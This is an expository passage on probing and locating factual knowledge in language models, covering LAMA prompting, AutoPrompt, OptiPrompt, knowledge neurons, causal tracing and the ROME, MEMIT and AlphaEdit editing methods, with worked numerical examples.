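| DirectX is developed by ___ | −2.21 | −1.06 |
| ___ released the DirectX | −1.77 | below −3.19 |
| DirectX is created by ___ | −2.23 | −2.30 |
| Average | −2.07 | below −2.18 |

With the first prompt alone, BERT gives "Intel" a probability of about 35% and "Microsoft" about 11%. Averaging the log probabilities across the prompts puts "Microsoft" ahead, because "Intel" is unlikely under the second prompt and a very low probability under any one prompt greatly lowers an answer's average.

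Learning a separate weight for each prompt worked better still, and brought the two BERT models to 39.6% and 43.9%. If a fact counts when any prompt succeeds, the figures are 52.6% and 56.1%. This measure is closest to the definition of knowledge as whatever some prompt brings out, but it is also the most vulnerable to lucky guesses, since every extra prompt is another chance to guess right.

### AutoPrompt: searching for words that work

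Jiang and colleagues also tried to construct prompts directly from the model's gradients, but found that the search was unstable and often produced unnatural English. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) made a similar search work in *AutoPrompt*, but gave up on keeping the prompts in natural English.

Their template consists of the subject, a few trigger tokens and the gap:

X T₁ T₂ T₃ T₄ T₅ ___

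Every fact with a given relation uses the same triggers, so the triggers used for France and Italy must also work for Marovia. Each trigger starts as BERT's placeholder for a hidden word, and the algorithm replaces them one at a time.

To replace a trigger, the algorithm runs the model on a batch of known facts and computes the gradient of the right answer's log-probability with respect to that trigger's embedding, its vector before the first layer. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to this vector would raise the log-probability fastest. If e(w) is the embedding of a vocabulary token w, the shortlist of replacements is

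V_cand = the k tokens w with the largest e(w) · ∇ log p(y | prompt)

where y is the right answer. Swapping the old token for w should change the log-probability by roughly (e(w) − e(old)) · ∇ log p. The term with the old token is the same for every candidate, so the algorithm can leave it out when ranking them.

This estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large one. The algorithm therefore tries each shortlisted token in the prompt, runs the model on a second batch of facts, and keeps the token that gives the right answers the highest probability. Without the shortlist, the model would have to run once for each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary.

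This example uses invented numbers to show one trigger replacement for the relation between a country and its capital. Each embedding has two numbers instead of 768, the current trigger is "the", the gradient is (0.2, 0.8), and the shortlist holds two tokens.

| Token | Embedding | Dot product with gradient | Estimated change | Average log-probability of right answers when tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
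| the (current) | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | −3.0 |
| government | (1, 1.5) | 1.4 | +1.2 | −2.6 |
| city | (2, 1) | 1.2 | +1.0 | −1.9 |
| seat | (0, 1) | 0.8 | +0.6 | not tried |
| banana | (2, −1) | −0.4 | −0.6 | not tried |

"Government" and "city" are both on the shortlist. "Government" ranks higher by gradient, but "city" works better on the second batch, so it replaces "the". The typical probability of a right answer rises from about 5% to about 15%. The algorithm then moves on to another trigger, and at the end it returns the prompt that did best on a further set of held-out facts.

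Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 facts per relation for this search and made sure none were in the test. They also barred the algorithm from using proper nouns or any answer from the training facts as triggers, since it could otherwise have put common answers into the prompt.

The prompts that the search found rarely read like English. For the genre of music that someone plays, it found "X freaking genre orchestra fiction acid ___", which BERT completed correctly 60% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the handwritten "X plays ___ music". Handwritten prompts did better where an ordinary phrase already fits the relation well. "X is the capital of ___" scored 81%, compared with 63% for the search's "X boasts native territory traditionally called ___".

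Across all 41 relations, AutoPrompt raised the smaller BERT's precision at 1 from 31.1% to 42.9% with five triggers and 43.3% with seven. It used only one prompt per relation, yet beat Jiang and colleagues' weighted combinations of prompts by almost four points.

Some of Shin and colleagues' results were also hard to interpret because prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. On questions that suited both models' vocabularies, BERT scored 45% and RoBERTa, a larger model trained on more text, scored 40%. They point out that this doesn't mean RoBERTa knows less, and its learned prompts contained more irrelevant words. In early trials on recognising paraphrases, neither handwritten nor learned prompts did much better than chance, and they drew no conclusion about whether BERT could recognise a paraphrase.

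### OptiPrompt: replacing words with free vectors

Since nobody could read AutoPrompt's prompts anyway, there was little reason to insist on real words. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped this requirement. Their method, OptiPrompt, replaces the trigger tokens with vectors V₁ to V_m that can take any value. The model accepts them because its first layer only ever receives vectors. For each relation r, training adjusts these vectors, and nothing else, to minimise

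L_r = −(1/|D_r|) Σ log P(o | s, V₁, …, V_m)

where the sum runs over the set D_r of training facts, each with a subject s and an object o. This is the average negative log-probability of the right answers.

In the example above, AutoPrompt had to jump from the embedding of "the" to that of another word. OptiPrompt could instead take a small step along the gradient, for example from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.4), even if no word has that embedding. It could then compute a new gradient and take another step, so it needs no shortlist and no separate run for each candidate.

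The vectors can start at random values or at the embeddings of a handwritten prompt. Starting from a handwritten prompt worked slightly better, with 48.6% accuracy against 47.6% for five random vectors and 48.1% for ten. The table shows how far the lower bound for the smaller BERT had moved in two years, and the prompt each method used for a person's country of citizenship.

| Method | Prompt for country of citizenship | Accuracy over 41 relations (%) |
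|---|---|---|
| Handwritten template | X is ___ citizen | 31.1 |
| Best mined or paraphrased prompt | X is a citizen of ___ | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt, five triggers | X m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ___ | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | X V₁ ___ V₂ | 48.6 |

(The figure for AutoPrompt is slightly lower than the original one because Zhong and colleagues tested its prompts again with LAMA's own vocabulary.)

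Citizenship shows how misleading a single template can be. The handwritten template scored exactly 0% because its sentence calls for an adjective, while LAMA's correct answers are country names. For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT predicted "Danish". The template "X is a citizen of ___" scored 41.5%.

The handwritten templates still did better on capitals, scoring 68% on one-to-one relations against 60% for OptiPrompt. Zhong and colleagues suspect that very few prompts work well for this relation and that an automatic search is unlikely to find them. They also found that OptiPrompt could get some correct answers from a network with random parameters, so part of its gain must come from the facts used to train the prompt.

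### From filling gaps to answering freely

All these scores apply to a narrow kind of question. LAMA includes only questions with single-token answers, because results for longer answers would also depend on how the researcher chose to decode them. This limit rules out "Port Anselm" as an answer and is the main reason LAMA omits two of the five relations in Google-RE. Researchers later found ways to fill several gaps in a row, and Youssef and colleagues describe three: filling each gap independently, filling them from left to right, and starting with the gap where the model is most confident.

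LAMA also covers a fixed list of relations and tests only whether a model can supply the object. Learning a prompt also requires hundreds of example facts with the same relation, so the method can't be used for most of the questions people ask. Many of the prompts work only with masked models because the blank comes before the end, as in "___ released the DirectX".

LAMA is still used as a quick check on left-to-right models. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they rely on documents rather than memory. Without documents, a model of about 3 billion parameters answered 40.3% of LAMA's questions after ordinary training, but only 3.8% after training on anonymised text. The drop is good evidence that the ordinary model's score mostly reflects facts it learned in training.

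Most newer tests ask ordinary questions and let the model answer in its own words. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues at Google, 2025) includes one such test, FACTS Parametric. It has 2,104 questions on subjects that many users ask about, and a model must answer without searching the web. Every answer appears in Wikipedia, which nearly all developers probably use for training, so a failure is more likely to mean that the model could not recall the fact than that the fact was missing from its training data. The team kept only questions that were difficult for a set of open models. Other language models grade the answers, so "Labour" and "Labor" can both count. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%.

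Some questions have more than one correct answer, for instance because reliable sources give different accounts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests whether a model can recall all of them, whereas LAMA would have counted one right answer as success. A grader marks each response as complete, partial or failed. A response fails if it contains no right answer or any wrong one. If 20 responses out of 100 are complete, 30 partial and 50 failed, the model gives the full set in 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, of the responses that did not fail.

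Even when a model can answer freely, the researcher still picks the questions, so a test can reveal only knowledge that somebody thought to ask about. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) call this availability bias in *Beyond Questions*. They instead name a subject, have the model list every fact it knows about the subject, and check the list against Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages per subject. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the facts in the sources that the model listed.

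In a test of 20 models on 500 subjects in September and October 2026, GPT-5.4 had the best balance of precision (67%) and recall (26%), and no model got above 35% recall. These figures depend on the grader, a small language model that agreed with people in 83% of cases. Low recall doesn't show that a model lacks the facts, since it can leave facts it knows off the list.

Other results from the same study show that the lower-bound argument still applies to current models. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects when it reasoned little before answering, but for only 15 when it reasoned a lot, and its recall rose from 17% to 31%. Its parameters were the same both times, so much of what it left out at first was knowledge it had. GPT-5.4 gave an empty list for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski suspect is due to safety training. Restricting it to a fixed list of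 relations raised its precision to 77% but cut its recall to 12%, which suggests that LAMA's fixed relations would also hide much of what a current model can produce.

Open-ended prompts also have the opposite problem. When asked about 100 subjects that Giordano and Razniewski had listed as non-existent, Llama 4 Scout supplied supposed facts about 91 and GPT-5.4 about 22. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. In a random sample of the articles' claims, 68.4% were true, and another 30.5% could not be confirmed or refuted from Wikipedia or selected websites. With LAMA, researchers knew the right answers in advance, but these unverified claims may be obscure knowledge or plausible inventions.

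### What prompting has over a separate classifier

When a prompt draws out a fact, the model has used its own parameters to turn the prompt into the answer, whereas a probe alone can't show that the model uses the fact.

Prompting also leaves less room for the test to learn the answers. A probe has its own trainable parameters, as Shin and colleagues point out, while a handwritten prompt has none. AutoPrompt learns its prompt from examples, but five tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 can carry at most about 74 bits. That is enough to favour a common answer but far too little to store hundreds of birthplaces. This argument is weaker for OptiPrompt, whose five vectors contain 3,840 adjustable numbers.

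Doing without a probe doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Shin and colleagues compared learned prompts with linear probes on telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. With a learned prompt, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the reviews correctly, compared with 88.8% for a linear probe on its hidden states. For BERT, the probe did better, with 83.4% against 82.3% for the prompt. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the prompting method also used a small classifier to decide which words in the gap should count as favourable.

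Handwritten prompts have the practical advantage of working on any model that accepts text. Probes need hidden states, and AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt need gradients. Developers of closed models usually provide neither, so outside researchers can usually test what GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 knows only by prompting it. Prompts in ordinary words can also carry over from one model to another. When Jiang and colleagues chose the weights for their combined prompts on the larger BERT and applied them to the smaller one, accuracy was 40.1%, slightly better than with weights chosen on the smaller model.

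## The view that facts are stored in particular neurons and layers

A correct answer to a prompt shows that a model can produce a fact, but not which parameters the answer depends on. To find those parameters, some researchers switch off neurons, repair damaged hidden states or rewrite weights, and record which answers change. Many conclude that a model stores its facts in the MLP modules, and that each fact depends on a few neurons or layers.

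### MLP modules as key-value memories

MLP modules are an obvious place to look, since they contain about two-thirds of the parameters in a transformer's layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each module works as a memory. They write its output for an input vector x as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where f is the neurons' non-linear function. Each row of K, called a key, holds one neuron's input weights, and the matching row of V, called a value, is that neuron's output vector. Engineers had already built memories of this kind on purpose, using the softmax function to make the weights on the values add up to 1. An MLP module has no such limit, so it can draw strongly on many values at once.

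To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and sampled 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each of the 160 neurons, they searched the training text for the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted a pattern.

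Neurons in layers 1 to 9 responded mostly to patterns of wording, and those in layers 10 to 16 mostly to patterns of meaning. For example, a neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". One in layer 13 responded to text that broke off in the middle of a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 to text about television programmes.

The team also tested whether a neuron's value predicts what usually follows its pattern. They compared the value with every token's vector, as a model does with its final hidden state, and checked whether the highest-scoring token was the one that followed the neuron's strongest trigger in the training text. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but matched for up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers. Random guessing would give 0.0004%, so the link is real, but it holds for only a small minority of neurons.

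A single neuron rarely determines a prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of examples, the top-ranked token for the module's whole output differed from the top-ranked token for every one of its neurons. In many of the remaining examples, the token was a very common word such as "the" or "of".

The annotators found patterns in text, such as "about television programmes", rather than facts. The experiment supports the idea that MLP modules recognise contexts and promote suitable words, but it does not show whether they store facts such as the capital of France. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value description.

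### A method from medical research

To test whether a neuron matters for an answer, researchers need a way to change that neuron and nothing else. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adapted one from the study of medical treatments. A drug may act on an illness directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the illness. Aspirin is then a mediator, and researchers want to separate the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through aspirin. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, the output to the patient's health, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin.

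Vig and colleagues used this method to study gender bias in GPT-2 and other models. In their example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%. After "The man said that", the figures are 2.4% and 31.5%. Swapping the words thus raises the ratio of "he" to "she" from about 0.14 to about 13, and this change is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the activation it has for "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its activation for "nurse".

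In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect on a bias as intervening on all of them. A few components might likewise account for the model's recall of a fact.

### How to find a knowledge neuron

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in the smaller BERT, which has 36,864 MLP neurons in all. They gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and examined the neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer. The score of a neuron is

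Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation for this prompt, and P(a) is the probability of the right answer when the researcher sets the activation to a. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the slope of P over that range. This method, called integrated gradients, originally measured how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output.

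A slope measured at a single point can be misleading. Suppose that the probability of "Dublin" is 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.78 and 0.80 when the neuron's activation is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that 4 is its normal value. The curve is almost flat at 4, so the slope there makes the neuron seem unimportant, but the integral of the slope from 0 to 4 is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. When only one neuron changes, the exact integral always equals the probability at the normal activation minus the probability at zero. A high score therefore means that the right answer would lose much of its probability if the neuron were set to zero. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral in 20 steps.

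A neuron can score highly because it handles the grammar of a prompt or one of its words. To remove such neurons, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" used several wordings for each fact, about nine on average, on the assumption that different wordings share the fact but not the incidental features. For each wording, it kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. It then kept only the neurons that passed this test for more than 70% of the wordings. It adjusted the 70% threshold for each relation until the relation's facts had an average of two to five knowledge neurons.

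The small number of neurons per fact, an average of 4.13 across 27,738 facts, is therefore a result of the choice of threshold. Most of these neurons were in BERT's top layers. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. So some of these neurons seem to belong to a relation, such as "capital of", rather than to a single fact.

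### Switching knowledge neurons off and turning them up

Dai and colleagues then set the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, or doubled them, and measured the probability of the right answer. For comparison, they did the same with neurons chosen only for being highly active. They also collected new text from Bing to see when the knowledge neurons became active without intervention.

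| Test | Knowledge neurons | Highly active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the right answer's probability at zero activation | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Change in the right answer's probability at double activation | +31.2% | −1.3% |
| Average activation on web text with subject and object, object hidden | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on web text with the subject only, a random word hidden | 0.019 | 2.312 |
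| Average activation on random prompts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The first two rows show relative changes, so a 29% drop would take a probability of 0.40 to about 0.28. Such a drop is not very surprising because the procedure selects neurons for their effect on this probability. The web texts are a more independent test because they played no part in the selection. The knowledge neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on a sentence that praised Dublin as a destination.

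They also tried to change facts. To replace an answer with embedding t by one with embedding t′, they changed the output vector v of each knowledge neuron to

v − t + 8t′

Changing about four neurons in this way altered BERT's answer in 48.5% of cases and produced the intended new answer in 34.4%. With the same number of randomly chosen neurons, the figures were 4.7% and 0%. In another experiment, the researchers set the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero to erase facts about places of birth from BERT. Its perplexity on birthplace prompts, which rises as the right answers become less probable, roughly doubled from 1,450 to 2,996, while its perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1%.

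These neurons affect BERT's answers, but the right answer usually keeps about 70% of its probability without them. Either they hold only part of the fact or BERT can also retrieve it in other ways. Dai and colleagues describe their studies as preliminary and note that they did not examine how knowledge neurons interact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reassessed whether such neurons hold knowledge at all.

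### Causal tracing

Findings about BERT may not hold for left-to-right models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 XL, a left-to-right model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The paper introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the hidden states that matter most when the model recalls a fact.

Their example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Causal tracing takes three runs:

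1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but replaces a single hidden state, at one token and after one layer, with the saved one from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

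The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of a hidden state are

TE = P_clean − P_corrupted

IE = P_restored − P_corrupted

where P is the probability of the right answer in each run. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted one. If restoring the state at "Needle" after layer 15 brings it back to 0.40, this state has an indirect effect of 0.30 out of a total of 0.50. Repeating the restored run for every token and every layer produces a map of where the important states are.

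Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could already complete. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Hidden states had large indirect effects at two sites. The late site, in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, was expected because the model predicts the next word from there. The early site was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the state after layer 15 at that token recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the total effect.

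The early site is more revealing because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. The hidden state at "Needle" is computed without the later words "is in downtown", so it can't depend on which fact the prompt requires. The model must already be gathering information about the Space Needle that might be useful later.

To learn which components do this, the team restored the outputs of MLP modules and of attention separately. Restoring a single module made almost no difference, so they restored each component across ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring the MLP modules recovered up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

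They also restored hidden states while fixing the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but states in higher layers kept most of theirs. So restoring an early state helps only if the MLP modules above it can process it, and by the higher layers that processing is complete. Fixing the attention outputs in the same way did not produce this pattern.

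Meng and colleagues inferred from these results that middle-layer MLP modules add memorised properties to the subject's hidden state, and that attention heads in later layers copy them to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP modules could store any fact equally well.

The early site sometimes comes before the end of the name. The important token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric", presumably because these words are enough to identify the company. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern, although attention in their first layers mattered more. Because restoring one module had so little effect, causal tracing points to a range of layers rather than a single location.

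### ROME: writing a new fact into one layer

If the account is right, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one of these MLP modules. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which alters the module's second matrix, W. This matrix turns the activations of the module's neurons into its output. ROME treats the full list of these activations for a subject as a key, k, and the output Wk as the value stored under that key. Every neuron in the module can thus contribute to a fact, whereas Dai and colleagues tied a fact to individual neurons.

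To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes the key k\*. This is the average of the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle", with various random texts in front of the name. It then searches by gradient descent for an output v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the module produced it at that token. The search also keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the Space Needle doesn't turn into something else. Finally, ROME replaces W with

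Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C = KKᵀ, which the team estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys K that the module already uses. The update is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

The formula solves a least-squares problem. ROME assumes that training has already made W map the old keys K to their values V with the smallest possible squared error, which means that WC = VKᵀ. The new matrix Ŵ should also keep this error as small as possible, but it must send k\* exactly to v\*. This constraint adds a term, so ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and multiplying on the right by C⁻¹ gives the update. The value of Λ then follows from Ŵk\* = v\*.

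A small example shows what an edit does to other facts. Let C and W both be the identity matrix, so that each key is its own value. The Space Needle has the key (1, 0), and its new value should be (0, 1). Since Wk\* is (1, 0), the difference v\* − Wk\* is (−1, 1), and the new matrix is

```
Ŵ  =  | 1  0 |  +  | -1 |  ×  | 1  0 |   =   | 0  0 |
      | 0  1 |     |  1 |                     | 1  1 |
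```

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the Space Needle | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), a landmark with an orthogonal key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a landmark with an overlapping key | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit gives the Space Needle its new value. The orthogonal key has a dot product of zero with (1, 0), so its output doesn't change. The overlapping key has a dot product of 0.6, so the edit adds 0.6 times the change, or (−0.6, 0.6), to its output. This moves the output for an unrelated landmark towards Paris.

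The matrix C lets ROME protect the keys that the module uses most. Suppose the module's existing keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). C then has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and C⁻¹k\* is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is zero, so the overlapping landmark keeps its output. But the output for the key (0, 1) now changes from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). No edit could change the output for (1, 0) and protect both landmarks, because (1, 0) is a linear combination of their keys.

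### How well ROME works

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts they assembled for the purpose. An edit passes the first test if it makes the new, false answer more probable than the true one, and the second if this also holds for other wordings of the same question. It passes the third if the true answer remains more probable for neighbouring subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle. The table gives the percentage of successes on each test for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, made one at a time.

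| Method | Edited prompt | Other wordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Further training of one layer on the new fact | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on how far weights can move | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Changing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The training methods either failed when the prompt was reworded or damaged neighbouring facts, while ROME did well on both counts. Changing knowledge neurons had almost no effect. This is evidence against the idea that a handful of neurons holds each fact in a model like GPT-2 XL, though it may only show that this way of editing them doesn't work.

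After a ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for "inventing the first vaccine". It wrongly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer both before and after the edit. These continuations suggest that ROME does more than attach a new word to one prompt.

Meng and colleagues also made edits at different tokens and layers. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, and carried over best to other wordings around layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation of causal tracing. However, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a model that is not a transformer, cites a finding by Hase and colleagues that the places identified by patching are not always the best ones to edit.

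ROME also has limits that a database would not have. An edit works in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still output "Space Needle" when prompted for a landmark in Seattle. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME to texts from models edited through limited further training. They were more likely to find the ROME texts consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent.

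### From one edit to thousands

ROME changes one fact at a time, and the side effects build up. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to make many edits together. If the columns of K₁ are the keys for the new facts and the columns of M₁ are their new values, the change to W is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − WK₁

C₀ plays the same role as C in ROME, and multiplying it by a larger constant gives the old facts more weight against the new ones. MEMIT computes the best compromise between all the old and new facts, whereas ROME forces the new key to produce exactly its new value. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J).

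The team used each method to add 10,000 facts from a set of questions and answers to GPT-J. After the MEMIT edits, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, and 89.7% when they were reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, it answered only 21.0% of the edited questions and 0.9% of the unrelated ones correctly.

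AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to guarantee that edits leave other facts alone. It takes a sample of keys K₀ to protect and computes a matrix P for which PK₀ = 0. It then allows only changes of the form ΔP, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the landmark example, protecting (0, 1) still allows an edit to the Space Needle. Protecting (0.6, 0.8) as well would make P zero, so no edit would be possible. Real keys have thousands of numbers and leave some directions almost unused, and AlphaEdit makes its changes in those directions.

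Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and then made many more edits. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact edits for which the new answer was more probable than the old one.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
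| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

The results for 2,000 edits closely match the original ones. By 5,000 edits, all four models were near 50%, the score expected from choosing randomly between the two answers. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether GPT-J's later recovery was real or a fault in the test. General abilities also declined. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 after 10,000 edits.

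After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B still ranked the true answer above the inserted one for 69.0% of neighbouring facts, down from 89.5% before editing. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the keys in its sample and the layers it edits.

Results on other models were mixed. AlphaEdit succeeded on 99.8% of edits in Qwen2.5-3B but on only 45% in Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this is because Gemma-2 rescales the output of an MLP module before adding it to the hidden state, whereas the method assumes it is added unchanged. On Phi-3, editing made almost no difference. Edited models also often wrote incoherent text. A fault in the published code may explain some of the incoherence, but it remained after Suresh and Hariharan replaced the suspect part.

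These methods can change up to a few thousand facts in some open models, but nobody can yet update a model's weights as freely as a database. The failures don't refute the view that MLP modules hold facts, since an editor could know where a fact is and still lack a clean way to rewrite it.

### Why interventions are stronger evidence than probes

Vig and colleagues object that probes measure only a correlation, since the model may never use the information a probe reads. An intervention avoids this problem, because if restoring only one hidden state makes "Seattle" much more probable, that state must have affected the answer.

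Vig and colleagues point out that researchers can run the same language model on the same prompt as often as they like, with and without a change to a single neuron. This lets them measure causes more directly than researchers in most other sciences can. Medical researchers, for example, can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so they have to compare groups of people and hope that the groups are alike.

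Causal tracing also involves no training, so it can't learn the answers as a probe might. But ROME searches for an output that produces the new answer, so a successful edit alone doesn't show that the old fact was stored in the same place. A component can also affect an answer by passing on information from elsewhere, and a model with several routes to a fact may not need that component.

Still, the edits rule out some simpler explanations, such as that the middle MLP modules only help the model choose a plausible kind of word, like the name of a city. In that case, rewriting one of them should have disturbed Seattle's other landmarks as much as the Space Needle. In the tests on GPT-2 XL, the new answer carried over to 96.4% of the other wordings, while the share of neighbouring subjects for which the model favoured the right answer over the new one fell by less than three percentage points.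 This is what one would expect if the module takes part in recalling facts about the edited subject.

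## The view that locating knowledge does not explain how text is generated

Someone who has used ROME to make GPT-2 XL say that the Space Needle is in Paris still doesn't know how the model turns a prompt into a sentence. Some researchers and philosophers think this gap is serious. They accept that probes can read information from hidden states and that interventions can change answers, but deny that these results explain how a model produces text.

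### The argument in premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. A location result tells us where someone can read information from a model, or where a change affects its output.
2. An explanation of generation tells us how the model's components select information, combine it and turn it into words.
3. The same location result is compatible with many different ways of selecting, combining and wording.
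4. So a location result does not, by itself, explain generation.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose causal tracing on "The capital of Marovia is" identifies one MLP module at the word "Marovia", and the only possible answers are "Delsk" and "Port Anselm". In the corrupted run they score 3 and 5, which gives "Delsk" a probability of 12%. Restoring the module's normal output raises this to 73%. The table lists three processes that would produce this result.

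| What the module does | Scores of "Delsk" and "Port Anselm" after restoring it | Probability of "Delsk" | The same, if later MLP modules keep their corrupted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the name of the capital | 6 and 5 | 73% | 73% |
| Lowers the score of the largest city | 3 and 2 | 73% | 73% |
| Identifies the country, so that a later MLP module can supply the capital | 6 and 5 | 73% | 12% |

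Distinguishing these processes requires experiments beyond the trace. Holding the later modules fixed singles out the last process, and comparing the module's direct contributions to the two scores separates the others. The third premise therefore doesn't rule out identifying the process by experiment.

Few people would dispute the conclusion as stated. These premises don't imply the stronger claim that locating a fact contributes nothing to an explanation. That claim would need a further premise about what counts as an explanation, and the two sides disagree about that.

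### Choices that come before the answer

Most of the experiments so far measure a single token at the end of a prompt. By writing the prompt, the researcher has already made many of the choices involved in producing a text. A model asked to describe Marovia may mention the capital or leave it out. Five true facts about the country can appear in 120 orders, and each can be worded in many ways. Tracing how a model completes "The capital of Marovia is" can't show why it would mention the capital at all.

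The tokens drawn first during decoding also affect what the model has to supply later. If the first token is "Delsk", the text may continue "is the capital of", and the model then has to supply the country. If the text begins with "Marovia's capital is", the model has to supply the city. A component that matters for one of these sentences may not matter for the other. The original work on knowledge neurons used BERT, so it involved only gap-filling.

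### Neurons for singular and plural

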